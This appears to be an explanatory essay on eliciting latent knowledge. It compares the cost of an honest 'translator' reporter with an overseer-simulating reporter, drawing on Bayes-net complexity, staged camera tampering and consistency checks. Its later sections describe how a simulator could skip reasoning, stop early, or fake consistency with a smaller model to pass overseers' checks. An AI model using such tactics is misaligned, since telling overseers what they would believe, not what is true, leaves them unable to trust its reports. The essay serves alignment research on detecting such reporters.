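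The computation needed for a probe or a map at one layer also grows more slowly than the model's. If designers make a network deeper in proportion to its width, its computation per token grows as $d^3$. A model with a thousand times the computation is then ten times as wide, so a probe needs ten times as much computation and a map at one layer needs a hundred times as much. If one probe were enough for every question, the computation for translation would grow only as the cube root of P, and it would match that of simulating even a fixed overseer only when P was extremely large.

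Some of the most compute-intensive methods train a whole language model to describe activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. A *verbaliser* receives one activation from the model under study and describes it in words. A *reconstructor* predicts the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate.

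The verbaliser has the same architecture as the model it describes, so writing one token takes it about as much computation as that model uses to process one. A 300-token description therefore takes about 300 times as much computation as processing the token it describes. If the model under study has processed a 10,000-token transcript, describing a single activation adds about 3% to the computation, but describing one for every token multiplies it by about 300. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off at the layer under study, adds computation during training but is not needed to read descriptions.

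If every model gets a verbaliser of its own size, the cost of a description grows in proportion to P. This is weak support for the premise that translation cost grows with the predictor, because the proportion follows from a design choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the verbaliser from a copy of the model under study, and their results do not show that a much smaller one would fail. A probe tests for one concept that a researcher chose in advance, while a verbaliser can mention anything. A translator that answers any question in ordinary language would need some of the verbaliser's language ability, but it might not need to write 300 tokens to say whether a diamond is safe.

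Training the pair requires repeated generation as well as reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on another language model's summaries of text snippets. After this stage, the pair explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average activation and 100% is perfect reconstruction. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the verbaliser writes descriptions, the reconstructor's error determines their scores, and both models improve.

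The final pairs explained 60–80% of the variance. The score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain required multiplying the steps by the same factor. If that trend continued, gaining the last few percent would require a very large number of additional steps.

Interest in such methods has grown partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic's interpretability team once focused on understanding the entire mechanism of a neural network, but it now gives more attention to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes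 of unwanted behaviour. Answering the particular questions these tasks raise may take far less work than a complete translation.

### Why a cheap reading can be wrong

A method can extract real information from a model and still report false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions were usually right about the theme of a text but sometimes included made-up details. For a passage about a dynasty, for example, a description might name a king who isn't in the passage. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so a reader can improve reliability by using more compute to generate more descriptions.

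In some cases, the researchers could test whether a description captured something the model was using. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn the change into numbers, and added these to the activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. This is good evidence that the description had captured the plan, although the edits sometimes produced odd lines.

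Beliefs are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know when a model suspects it is being tested, but they had no independent record of what it believed, so they could only check whether the descriptions varied as expected. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for test transcripts than for ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. This supports the method on average but does not confirm any particular description.

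Training a reader to answer questions directly brings back the original problem. Researchers have built *activation oracles*, models that answer questions about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that training these oracles requires cases where researchers already know what the activations contain, so the oracles' answers elsewhere depend on how the training generalises. The reconstruction objective needs no such labels, but it rewards any text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, even if that text is false or unreadable.

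The vault example shows that a translator can need little computation and still be wrong. Suppose the predictor's activations contain one pattern for "the diamond is on its pedestal" and another for "the film will show a diamond on its pedestal". A designer trains a linear probe on scenes without successful tampering, where both patterns give the right answer. In the transistor attack, the patterns give different answers because the thief takes the diamond while the film still shows it in place. A probe that had learned the pattern for the film would indicate that the diamond was safe, and it would use exactly as many multiplications as a probe that detected the theft.

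## How the cost of simulation grows with the overseer's reasoning

A simulator that copies what one person concludes from watching the film uses roughly the same amount of computation on every scene, and translation eventually takes more. While trying to rule out this kind of simulator, Christiano and colleagues came across another kind that needs more computation.

### A hundred flaws in a camera

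The first step is to change who supplies the labels. A trusted person, the operator, runs the vault's actuators by hand and tries to fool an observer, who sees only the film and the list of actions. The operator then labels the scene, taking over the role of overseer. Because operators plan the tricks themselves, they can correctly label scenes that would fool someone just as clever.

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer makes the same mistake, so its answer disagrees with the label.

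The simulator can recover by checking for all hundred flaws. It then does *best-effort inference*, which means using the available computation to draw the best conclusions it can from the observations, within the overseer's model of the world. It finds any trick that the operator could have explained to the observer. Christiano and colleagues argue that it fails on the operator's scenes only when the predictor has also missed the trick, in which case the translator fails too. But it would still miss the transistor attack, however long it ran, because no node in the overseer's net represents the cause.

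How much work this simulator does depends on the scenes. Suppose that each missed theft adds one unit of loss, that a particular flaw is behind a fraction $q$ of the training scenes, and that checking for it takes $c$ operations. With a speed penalty of $\lambda$ per operation, the check is worth making when

$$q>\lambda c$$

Suppose each of the hundred flaws is behind a theft in one scene in 10,000, and each check takes $10^{12}$ operations, the same as a complete translation. If $\lambda$ is $10^{-17}$, every check is worth making, and the hundred checks add $10^{-3}$ to the simulator's total, compared with $10^{-5}$ for the translator. If $\lambda$ is $10^{-15}$, no check is worth making. The simulator then misses a theft in 1% of scenes, which adds $10^{-2}$ to its total, compared with a penalty of $10^{-3}$ for the translator.

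Still, a hundred checks take only $10^{14}$ operations, and translation will take more than that once the predictor is large enough. A longer list of flaws would only raise the predictor size at which this happens. Translation keeps its advantage only if the search for flaws keeps growing with the predictor. The search grows quickly if a trick needs several flaws at once and none of them can be detected on its own, since a hundred flaws form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five.

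### Why inference can take so long

A Bayes net with 100 binary nodes has $2^{100}$ states, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. The most direct way to find the probable causes of a piece of film is to go through every state and add up the probabilities of those that fit the film. A computer that examined $10^{18}$ states a second would need about 40,000 years.

Probably no method avoids this kind of growth for every net. Cooper showed in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (1990) that exact inference is NP-hard, so a method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the net's size would lead to a similarly fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

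Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the result holds because a net can encode satisfiability, the problem of whether any choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The net has a node for each variable, which is true or false with equal probability. It also has a node for each condition in the formula, and a chain of nodes whose last node is true exactly when every condition holds. The probability that the last node is true is therefore the fraction of choices that satisfy the formula. For "(a or b) and (not-a or c)", four of the eight choices work, so the probability is 1/2. With 100 variables, distinguishing a probability of zero from one of $1/2^{100}$ would be enough to determine whether the formula has a solution.

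An approximate answer would be good enough for the vault, where a 98% chance of theft and a 99% chance lead to the same decision. But Dagum and Luby (1994), in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that guaranteeing an approximation is also NP-hard, whether the answer must be within a fixed distance of the true probability or within a fixed ratio of it. The ratio case follows from the encoding above, because a probability within a factor of two of zero must be zero.

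Random sampling doesn't solve the problem in general. One could run the net forwards many times and keep the runs that produce the observed film, but if that film appears in one run in $10^{12}$, a trillion runs will yield about one usable run. Huggins notes that no fast randomised method can work for all nets unless NP problems have fast randomised solutions, which few experts expect.

### Treewidth

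Nets of the same size can differ enormously in difficulty, depending on how tangled they are. The usual measure of this is *treewidth*. To find it, one first draws a line between any two nodes that have arrows into the same node, and turns all the arrows into plain lines. One then removes the nodes one at a time, joining each removed node's remaining neighbours to each other. The largest number of neighbours that any node has when it is removed depends on the order of removal, and the treewidth is the smallest value that any order gives. A simple chain has treewidth 1, because removing its nodes in order from one end never removes a node with more than one neighbour. If each of 100 nodes has a line to every other, the treewidth is 99.

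Dechter (2013), in *Bucket elimination*, describes a method of inference that follows the same steps. When it removes a node, it adds up the probabilities over that node's values and stores the results in a table, with one entry for each combination of the neighbours' values. If every node has two values, a treewidth of $w$ means tables of up to $2^w$ entries, so a net of $n$ nodes takes roughly

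$$n\times 2^{w}$$

steps. For 100 nodes and a treewidth of 20, this is about $10^8$ steps instead of $10^{30}$. Doubling the number of nodes at the same treewidth doubles the work, whereas raising the treewidth to 40 multiplies it by a million.

The computation needed to simulate an overseer grows only in proportion to the number of separate facts the overseer learns, but it grows steeply when new facts bear on each other. Extra observations can reduce it, because a node with a known value no longer needs table entries for its other values. In one of Dechter's examples, observing a single node makes a six-node net as easy to handle as a tree. More cameras might therefore help the overseer and also make the overseer easier to simulate.

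A cleverer method probably couldn't cope with high treewidth in nets in general. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) proved in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that no algorithm that accepts arbitrary nets can handle large treewidth in polynomial time if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This unproved but widely held hypothesis is that the time needed to solve a standard version of satisfiability grows exponentially with the number of variables. They left open whether nets with some other special structure might be easy.

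### Reusing the predictor's inference

The same difficulty arises in the predictor's own net, so a translator that reuses the predictor's results may keep its advantage as inference gets harder.

Suppose both nets have 100 nodes and the scenes become more tangled, so that the treewidth of each net rises from 20 to 40. Inference then goes from about $10^8$ steps to $10^{14}$ for both the predictor and the simulator. If the predictor has a node for the diamond's location, the translator still only has to read that node. The argument for a speed penalty is strongest in this case, because the computation needed for simulation grows in step with P while the computation needed for translation stays the same.

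However, inference can become harder in one net without becoming harder in the other. If the overseer's 100 nodes form a tree, simulation takes a few hundred steps regardless of what the predictor does. People with a crude picture of the vault take little computation to simulate, but they are also the easiest for a clever plan to mislead. Conversely, a predictor with better concepts might easily solve problems that are hard in the overseer's net, and then the translator saves more computation than the predictor spent.

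An overseer who labels a scene from the film and the actions alone produces the label in R operations of thought, which a simulator with the same film can repeat. Simulation therefore never needs much more than R operations, however hard exact inference would be, and problems too hard for the overseer to solve don't affect the comparison. AI assistance can raise R, but the limit still applies.

This limit doesn't apply to an operator's labels, because the operator remembers choosing flaw 9. The operator can say what happened with almost no computation, but anyone without that memory has to search, so simulation can take far more computation than R. The amount depends on how much work it takes to reach the overseer's answer from what the simulator can see, so the premise that it grows with R is slightly inaccurate.

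### Easy training scenes

None of this helps if the training scenes don't require hard inference. Christiano and colleagues point out that if exact inference in the overseer's net were feasible, simulation would again take a constant amount of computation. They find that implausible for the world as a whole, which contains all kinds of exponentially hard problems, but the simulator only has to solve the problems that affect its training score.

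Approximate inference may well be easy for ordinary scenes. The proofs that it is hard depend on nets with extreme probabilities, and *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gave a fast randomised method for nets without them. As Huggins describes the condition, the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities of any value of a node, across all settings of the node's parents, must not exceed some fixed power of the net's size. A camera that almost always shows a diamond when there is one, and shows one 1 time in 1,000 when there isn't, gives a ratio of about 1,000. If the camera never shows a diamond when there isn't one, the ratio is infinite and the method's guarantee no longer applies.

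Extreme probabilities can also make inference easier when they mean that most things go as expected. *Average-Case Analysis of a Search Algorithm for Estimating Prior and Posterior Probabilities* (Poole, 1993) proposes a search that can stop at any stage with an estimate and a bound on its error. It is best suited to diagnosing systems that work most of the time. Suppose a vault has 100 parts, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being broken. There are $2^{100}$ combinations of working and broken parts, but the 5,051 with at most two broken parts account for more than 99.9% of the probability. The search would take longer for film that only a rarer combination could explain, but a weak AI running the vault on ordinary days won't produce much film like that.

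### What a useful training question needs

Designers would therefore have to add hard questions on purpose. A question favours the translator if simulation takes much more computation than translation or leads to more errors. For that, it has to meet these conditions:

- The predictor has already worked out the answer. Otherwise the translator has nothing to read, and either gives a wrong answer or has to do the inference itself.
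- The overseer's label is correct. Otherwise the translator loses points for telling the truth.
- The simulator has no cheap route from the film and the actions to the label. That includes predicting the overseer's conclusion without following the reasoning.

A simulator can always give up on a hard question, which saves computation, but then its loss goes up.

Hard questions could be rare and still matter, because the penalty depends on average computation. Suppose that simulation takes $10^{13}$ fewer operations than translation on each easy question but $10^{17}$ more on each hard one. The translator then has the lower average if more than about one question in 10,000 is hard. Unfortunately, a reporter that simulated on the easy questions and translated on the hard ones would have a lower average than either.

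Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some dataset gives translation a large enough advantage over simulation, and they left the search for one to future research. If they had to train a reporter at short notice, they would include scenes that are as hard as possible for a bad reporter but easy for one that has information about what really happened. They had no good method for producing such scenes and would have relied on highly skilled labellers to invent them.

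### An encrypted message

Encrypted messages don't provide questions that only the translator can answer, because the predictor can't decrypt them. Suppose the operator writes a sentence, encrypts it with a random 128-bit key, holds the result up to the camera, and asks what the sentence was. The operator knows the answer, so the label is correct, but anybody else would have to try about $1.7\times10^{38}$ keys on average. The predictor's state doesn't contain the sentence, so neither the translator nor the simulator can answer, as Christiano and colleagues observe. Giving the predictor footage of the operator writing the sentence doesn't help, because the simulator can read the sentence from the same footage.

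The predictor could break a weaker cipher. A 40-bit key has about $10^{12}$ possible values, so trying them all at 1,000 operations each takes $10^{15}$ operations, which a predictor with P at $10^{18}$ could perform. Training would reward this effort only if the film depended on the message, so suppose the message tells a robot what time to move. The predictor now has to decrypt the message to forecast the film. However, the forecast film shows the robot moving at that time, so the simulator can read the time from it without decrypting the message. In general, when the predictor has to solve a problem to forecast the film, the film also tends to show the solution.

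The operator can avoid this by making the film reveal very little of the solution. Suppose the message contains a twelve-digit number, and the robot turns left if the sum of the digits is even and right if it is odd. The predictor has to recover all twelve digits to forecast the turn, but the film reveals only whether their sum is odd or even. Asking what the number was meets every condition on the list. The translator can read the digits from the predictor's state, while the simulator has to break the cipher again.

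The question is contrived, however. Gradient descent might never find a predictor that breaks ciphers, and would then produce one that guesses the turn correctly half the time. Even if it did find a cipher-breaking predictor, a reporter that had learned to read decrypted numbers might still simulate the overseer when asked about the diamond.

### A staged theft

A staged theft is closer to what the vault's owner cares about. The operator has an accomplice take the diamond while flaw 9 keeps old footage on the screen. The operator can check the pedestal in person, so the label is correct.

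It is less certain that the predictor has inferred what happened, because a predictor that had detected nothing would also forecast film of an undisturbed diamond. Christiano and colleagues reason that a predictor that correctly forecasts film on which everything looks fine must have identified the flaw, but this holds only if the film would have looked different without the flaw. The operator could arrange this by having the accomplice walk into view before the old footage starts. A predictor that had not detected the flaw would then forecast film of a theft.

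This gives the simulator a clue, since a thief who walks in and then vanishes from the film is suspicious. If every such scene in training were a theft, the simulator could learn to answer "gone" without looking for a flaw. To prevent this, the operator would have to include about as many scenes in which the vault stops the thief and the film looks the same.

The simulator might also avoid the search by running the recorded actions forwards. If the overseer's net describes the camera's software line by line, the simulator can follow what each command does to the camera without guessing. A search is necessary if the overseer thinks of the software as a list of possible flaws, or if part of the cause is missing from the record. For example, the accomplice might send the commands from a laptop off camera, and then both the predictor and the simulator would have to work backwards from the traces.

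Even then, the search must take more compute than translation, or the simulator wins, and no more than the predictor has available, or the predictor misses the trick. Suppose that translation takes a thousandth of P, that each check takes $10^{12}$ operations, and that the predictor has no faster way to search than the simulator. With P at $10^{18}$, the search must take between $10^{15}$ and $10^{18}$ operations. Checking flaws one at a time takes $10^{14}$, which is too few. Pairs take $5\times10^{15}$ and sets of three take $1.6\times10^{17}$, so both are suitable, but sets of four take $3.9\times10^{18}$, which is too many. With P at $10^{21}$, only sets of four and five would be suitable. As the predictor grew, the operator would have to keep inventing working thefts that depended on more flaws at once.

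## Shortcuts that spare a simulator the overseer's full reasoning

Harder thefts increase the computation needed for simulation only if the simulator has to repeat the overseer's work. Training rewards a reporter for giving the overseer's answer, however the reporter reaches it. A simulator can therefore skip reasoning that would not change the answer, or replace a long argument with a short rule, and may need far fewer than R operations.

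Suppose an overseer goes over each scene three times, using $10^{15}$ operations each time, and the second and third passes change the answer in one scene in a thousand. If each wrong answer adds one unit of loss, a simulator that skips those passes adds $10^{-3}$ to its average loss and saves $2\times10^{15}$ operations per scene. Skipping them is worthwhile if the speed penalty $\lambda$ is above $5\times10^{-19}$ per operation. At such penalties, the extra passes triple R without making the overseer any harder to simulate.

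### Learning from past labels

The most familiar shortcut is pattern recognition. After training on enough labelled scenes, a reporter can learn which films go with which answers, much as a strong chess player judges at a glance a position that a beginner must work through move by move. The trained reporter does the same number of operations on each scene, whether the overseer thought about it for a minute or a month.

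Pattern recognition goes wrong on unusual scenes, so a better simulator would use it for most scenes and reason in full about the rest. Suppose recognising a pattern takes $10^{11}$ operations, the full reasoning takes $R = 10^{18}$, and one scene in a thousand needs the full reasoning. The average is then about $10^{15}$ operations per scene, a thousandth of R. This average still grows with R, but translation must now take fewer than $10^{15}$ operations, rather than $10^{18}$, to use less compute than simulation.

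### Borrowing the predictor's model of people

A predictor needs some model of how people think to predict video that includes people. Christiano and colleagues expect that a reporter trained jointly with the predictor would almost inevitably draw on that model instead of building its own model of the overseer.

How much time this saves depends on what the predictor has already computed. If it has only a general ability to model people, the reporter can apply that ability to the overseer. This shortens the reporter's description, but the reporter still has to do the overseer's inference. Suppose instead that the overseer sits in view of the camera and switches on a red light whenever they think the diamond has gone. The predictor then has to infer what the overseer will believe in order to forecast the light. The simulator can read the result, so the computation it needs no longer depends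 on R. It may even need less computation than translation, since a belief about the diamond is already in human terms.

Designers can avoid this leak by keeping the overseers off camera and collecting their labels later, so that no forecast depends on them. Christiano and colleagues also recommend training some reporters on data the predictor has never seen, which would leave the predictor unsure what the overseers can detect.

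Some entrants in a 2022 contest for solutions proposed detecting simulators by training another model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations. They would penalise the reporter if this worked. The Alignment Research Center replied that any simulator has a scrambled version that gives the same answers but is useless for other tasks. If the original simulator takes much less computation than translation, the scrambled version can take less too.

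Christiano and colleagues decided not to focus on reporters that borrow the predictor's knowledge of people, because a reporter without that knowledge could still build its own model of the overseer. They expect a method that rules out the home-made model to deal with the borrowed one as well. This reasoning works for description length, because a home-made model adds only a fixed number of bits. It is less convincing for running time, because a simulator that reads a finished belief from the predictor avoids the overseer's inference, which a home-made simulator has to do.

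### Stopping early

A simulator can also save time by answering as soon as it can tell what the overseer will believe. This matters most when the speed penalty also covers the predictor's computation up to the values the reporter reads. That variant of the penalty seemed to favour the translator.

Christiano and colleagues respond with the example of a robber who, before deciding whether to steal the diamond, tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond in place whatever happens. The robber is skilled enough to leave no clue, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, the overseer is certain to believe that the diamond is safe, even though nobody can yet say whether it will be stolen.

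Suppose the predictor uses $10^{15}$ operations for each minute of the scene, the robber tampers at minute 10, and the theft either happens or doesn't at minute 30. The translator needs all 30 minutes of the prediction, which take $3\times10^{16}$ operations. A simulator that notices the tampering needs only the first 10 minutes, or $10^{16}$ operations, to answer that the diamond is safe.

A reporter that works like this searches for an argument that lets it stop. Its designers want it to stop only when it finds an argument that the diamond really will be in the room, or really will not. It can stop sooner if it also accepts an argument that the overseer will *believe* the diamond is in the room, and sooner still if it answers "safe" whenever the overseer is unlikely to become confident that the diamond is gone. Overseers label only the cases they are sure of, so such a scene will almost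 never enter the training data with the label "gone".

Searching for such arguments takes computation, but it can easily save more than it uses. If the search takes $10^{12}$ operations and success saves a minute of the predictor's work, it needs to succeed only once in a thousand attempts to break even. The argument can also be rough. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it might come from a faster, less accurate simulation that sometimes produces an answer with enough confidence.

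A reader commenting on the contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, pointed out that the robber example relies on tampering in the training data, and offered a version that does not. Another such version uses a power cut. If power cuts freeze the picture at minute 10 in some training scenes, and the overseer always concludes, correctly, that the diamond is safe, then a reporter that answers at minute 10 is right every time and saves 20 minutes of computation. After training, it will also report that the diamond is safe when a thief cuts the power.

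The Alignment Research Center found the same weakness in contest entries that proposed penalising a reporter for reading too many of the predictor's activations. A reporter that can choose which activations to read will sometimes need fewer of them to determine what the overseer will believe than to determine what is true.

### Comparing answers across scenes

All these shortcuts treat each scene on its own. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose *consistency checks*, which involve running the same predictor on many inputs and looking for patterns in the reporter's answers. For instance, an overseer might find two scenes with nearly identical actions but obvious tampering in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that scene, it may be reporting what people can see.

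The Alignment Research Center describes a longer series of robbery attempts. In each one, the robber puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the room with the diamond still in it. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. In the tenth, it goes up between two frames, so the film shows nothing odd. A translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a simulator abruptly switches from "gone" to "safe".

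Contest entrants wanted to penalise such jumps whenever the predictor's internal state has changed only a little. But a small change in the state may represent a large change in the world. For example, if the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" would change the state only slightly, but an honest reporter would have to reverse its answer.

Unlike the operator's staged thefts, consistency checks don't need correct labels, so designers can run them on scenes that no overseer understands, such as the transistor attack.

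### A suspicious correlation

The most detailed example from Christiano and colleagues uses a property of the vault's actions, which they call X. X might be repeated reading of one memory location, which can corrupt adjacent memory and so help someone tamper with the camera. Overseers can notice X but do not know why it matters.

A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them, which it does 1% of the time. The film shows a safe diamond if the vault succeeds or if tampering hides the theft. When X is present, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering, and the overseer assigns 1%. If tampering and a successful defence are independent, the predictor will forecast a safe diamond in about 50% of films with X, whereas the overseer would expect one in about 2%.

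Suppose we ask each reporter about many scenes with X. The translator's answers follow the predictor's internal state, so it reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time.

The simulator starts from the films. Half of them show the theft, which rules out both a safe diamond and successful tampering. The other half show a diamond on its pedestal, and the overseer knows two explanations for that, each of which they consider equally likely. The simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of all scenes and a safe diamond in about 25%. It hardly ever reports both, because once one explanation accounts for the film there is no need for the other. These are the resulting joint probabilities:

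| Given X | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering, diamond safe | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Tampering, diamond gone | 48.5% | 24.6% |
| No tampering, diamond safe | 0.5% | 24.6% |
| No tampering, diamond gone | 50.5% | 50.5% |

If the simulator's two answers were independent, it would report both together in about 6% of scenes, 25 times as often as it does. Christiano and colleagues give the simulator's figure for both as 0.5%, but that is its share of the films that show a diamond, which are half the total. The correlation between the simulator's answers is about −0.32, compared with zero for the translator's.

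The designers can also predict the direction of bias in the simulator's answers. Because films with X show a safe diamond more often than the overseer expects, a simulator has to spread the surplus over the overseer's explanations, which makes them look like alternatives to each other. The designers would therefore penalise negative correlations between them in this case, and positive correlations where films look safe less often than the overseer expects.

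Christiano and colleagues say that in cases like this the simulator's correlation will always be more negative than the translator's, even if tampering and defence are not independent. Another reader of *Prizes for ELK proposals* correctly questioned this, because the simulator's answers depend only on the films and the overseer's beliefs, not on how the two events are actually related. Suppose the vault can respond in only one way at a time, and that when X is present it stops the robber 25% of the time and tampers with the camera 25% of the time. An honest reporter would never report both, which gives a correlation of −0.33. The simulator's correlation would still be −0.32, so the check would penalise the honest reporter slightly more.

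### Provers who cannot confer

Even if a simulator's answers are inconsistent at first, training will push it to hide the inconsistency. Christiano and colleagues explain why hiding it might be hard by comparing the problem to *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover and decides whether to believe its claim.

A single prover can work out its most convincing next statement using memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. It therefore cannot convince a careful verifier of any claim that needs more memory than that to check. With two provers who cannot communicate, the verifier can check a much broader class of claims. Each prover has to answer without knowing what the other has been asked, and finding false answers that pass the verifier's checks is generally impossible even in exponential time.

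Some maps cannot be coloured with three colours without giving two neighbouring regions the same one. A single prover who claims to have coloured such a map can avoid detection for a while by naming two different colours whenever the verifier asks about two neighbours. With two provers, the verifier can ask one about a region and the other about either the same region or a neighbour. Their answers must match for the same region and differ for neighbours. To pass every check, the provers would have to agree beforehand on a colour for every region, but no valid colouring exists, so they will fail on some pair of questions.

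A reporter answering questions about one scene is like one of two provers who can't see what the other prover was asked. If the designers choose sets of scenes at random, there are exponentially many sets that its answers might have to be consistent with. An honest reporter can ignore the other scenes, because true answers about a single predictor are consistent with each other. Honesty might then take the least computation of any way to pass the consistency check.

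The comparison with map colouring is limited, because every false colouring fails at least one check, while Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false story about the vault can always pass them all. If none could, the checks alone would establish the truth. In practice, people choose between consistent stories partly by making assumptions, such as that simple explanations that worked before will keep working. So the checks help only if finding a false story that passes them takes more computation than translation does.

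### Faking consistency with a smaller model

A simulator could pass the correlation check by adjusting answers based on the overseer's beliefs. It would find pairs of answers that should be correlated according to the check, then shift them in the opposite direction while still explaining the same film.

With X present, the simulator could report both tampering and a safe diamond in about 8.4% of scenes, and each alone in about 20.6%. Films that show a theft still make up 50.5%. The two answers would be exactly independent, as the translator's are, but the simulator would report a safe diamond in 29% of scenes when the diamond is actually safe in 1%.

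To do this, the simulator has to use the fact that films with X look safe more often than the overseer expects. The obvious way to find that out is to run the predictor on a number of scenes with X. A hundred runs would take 100 times P. If translation takes a thousandth of P, that is 100,000 times as much computation as translating, so a speed penalty would easily favour honesty.

Christiano and colleagues think the simulator could avoid those runs by using an intermediate model with a little more knowledge than the overseer. If the overseer's Bayes net has size $N$, this model might have size $2N$, while the predictor has size $10^{12}N$. Where the intermediate model's answers differ from the overseer's, the overseer is probably wrong, so the simulator can use those differences to determine which way to shift its own answers.

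If one run of a model takes computation in proportion to its size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take $2{,}000N$. Translation takes a thousandth of the predictor's computation, or $10^9N$. Faking consistency therefore takes 500,000 times less computation than translation, and a larger predictor would widen the gap.

In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a critic objected that a model of size $2N$ would miss most of the predictor's knowledge. Designers could include scenes with a second property, X2, that helps tampering in ways the intermediate model does not capture. The simulator would have no basis there for choosing which way to shift its answers, so it would fail the checks while the translator passed.

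If X2 affects one check in a thousand and each failure adds one unit to the total, the simulator's penalty for inconsistency is about $10^{-3}$ higher. If translation takes $10^{15}$ operations and the simulator takes negligibly few by comparison, the translator has the lower total when $\lambda$ is below $10^{-18}$. The critic concluded that designers should be able to tune the penalties so that the translator has the lower total.

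The reply was that the simulator would fail only slightly more often, and its speed would make up for this. Hiding most of a correlation takes only a rough estimate of how far the predictor's probabilities differ from the overseer's. The largest differences cause the most suspicious correlations, and the intermediate model would probably find those too. The critic saw no reason why doubling the size of the overseer's model should remove most of its disagreements with a predictor a trillion times larger.

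Neither had measurements, and size alone is a poor guide. The critic's claim is most plausible for the attacks that matter most, which exploit knowledge far removed from the overseer's. But the simulator only needs to know that half the films with X show a safe diamond, not why X helps tampering, and it could learn this statistic from the training scenes. An intermediate model that stored such statistics could pass many checks without understanding anything, provided the checks used properties that came up often in training.

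The reply's second point is harder for the designers to answer. The overseer is wrong about some correlations, so true answers will sometimes look inconsistent, and a simulator that adjusts to the checks may look more consistent than the truth. Lowering $\lambda$ would then make things worse, because it gives the checks more weight. If honest answers always did best on the checks, the designers could keep lowering $\lambda$ until the translator won. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they have very little idea whether it is fatal. The person who replied to the critic agreed that a check on which the translator always did best would have no clear counterexample yet, but suspected that someone could find one.

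### A translator among the shortcuts

The critic also considered a reporter that uses the intermediate model when the reporter is confident that this model covers everything relevant, and otherwise translates the predictor's internal state. If shortcuts answer 90% of questions with $10^{11}$ operations each and the rest need a translation that takes $10^{15}$, the average is about $10^{14}$ operations per question, a tenth of what translating every time would take.

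Christiano and colleagues would count a reporter of this kind as a partial success. They hope to improve the penalties until a typical bad reporter learns to translate the predictor's state and uses that knowledge alongside its other methods, though they put the chance of this below 50%. The reporter in the robber example already works this way. It checks for evidence that the diamond is really there, which requires some translation, and for evidence that the overseer will think it is.

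A mixed reporter is still dangerous, because it gives wrong answers whenever a trick fails. But its existence would mean that the designers had found a task that requires translation. Christiano and colleagues regard finding such a task as the hardest part of the problem. The designers would then have to separate the translator from the tricks.

If the designers knew the tricks, they could supply them and search for the component that scores best when combined with them. The penalties would prevent this component from being an overseer simulator, since by assumption the best-scoring reporter uses translation. The designers would then discard the tricks and use the component alone to get truthful answers.

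The people training a reporter generally will not know a simulator's shortcuts, because these depend on the predictor, the overseer and the training scenes. Christiano and colleagues suggest finding them with *imitative generalization*, which searches for information that people can use, rather than training a model to answer directly. People with AI assistants would try to score as well as possible under the same penalties as the reporter, and the search would look for the information that helped them most. That information might include a dictionary from the predictor's nodes to human concepts, along with advice on when to stop early. The same people could then use the dictionary to answer truthfully and ignore the advice.

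This works only if the search finds useful tricks at least as well as ordinary training does. Christiano and colleagues think that people's existing knowledge could give the search an advantage. But the search also has to put its findings into a form that people can use, which may take more resources than building the same tricks directly into a network.

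## Whether the overseer's computation can exceed the predictor's

A simulator's shortcuts save the most when the overseer stays the same while the predictor grows. But anyone who can pay for a larger predictor can probably also pay for better AI assistants to help the people who write the labels. If those assistants make the overseer's reasoning long enough, simulation might take more computation than translation for predictors of any size.

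### A question in the comments

A reader commenting on the report by Christiano and colleagues questioned its objection to penalising description length, which is that only the translator's description grows with the predictor. As the reader understood it, the simulated overseer has learned as much from AI helpers as the compute budget allows. More compute for the predictor would then also mean more for the helpers, so the simulator would have to become more complex too. The reader added that the report seemed to allow for this growth when discussing running time, where it describes a simulator that "tries its best at inference", and asked why it did not do so for description length.

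One author replied that something similar applies to both, and gave two reasons for saying more about running time. The first was that designers can plausibly keep generating harder computations, whereas there may be a fixed limit to how complex a theory people can reach by doing science. For instance, adding a digit to a lock's combination makes the search for it ten times longer, but the overseer needs no new concepts to understand the longer combination.

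The second reason was the computation needed to train the assistants. The author usually imagined that they share their parameters with the predictor, because training many separate parameters would take much more computation. But a reporter attached to the predictor can use the shared parameters too, so the assistants add little to the simulator's description. Sharing parameters doesn't reduce running time in the same way. If the overseer consulted an assistant 100 times about a scene, a faithful simulator would have to run that assistant 100 times, even with shared parameters.

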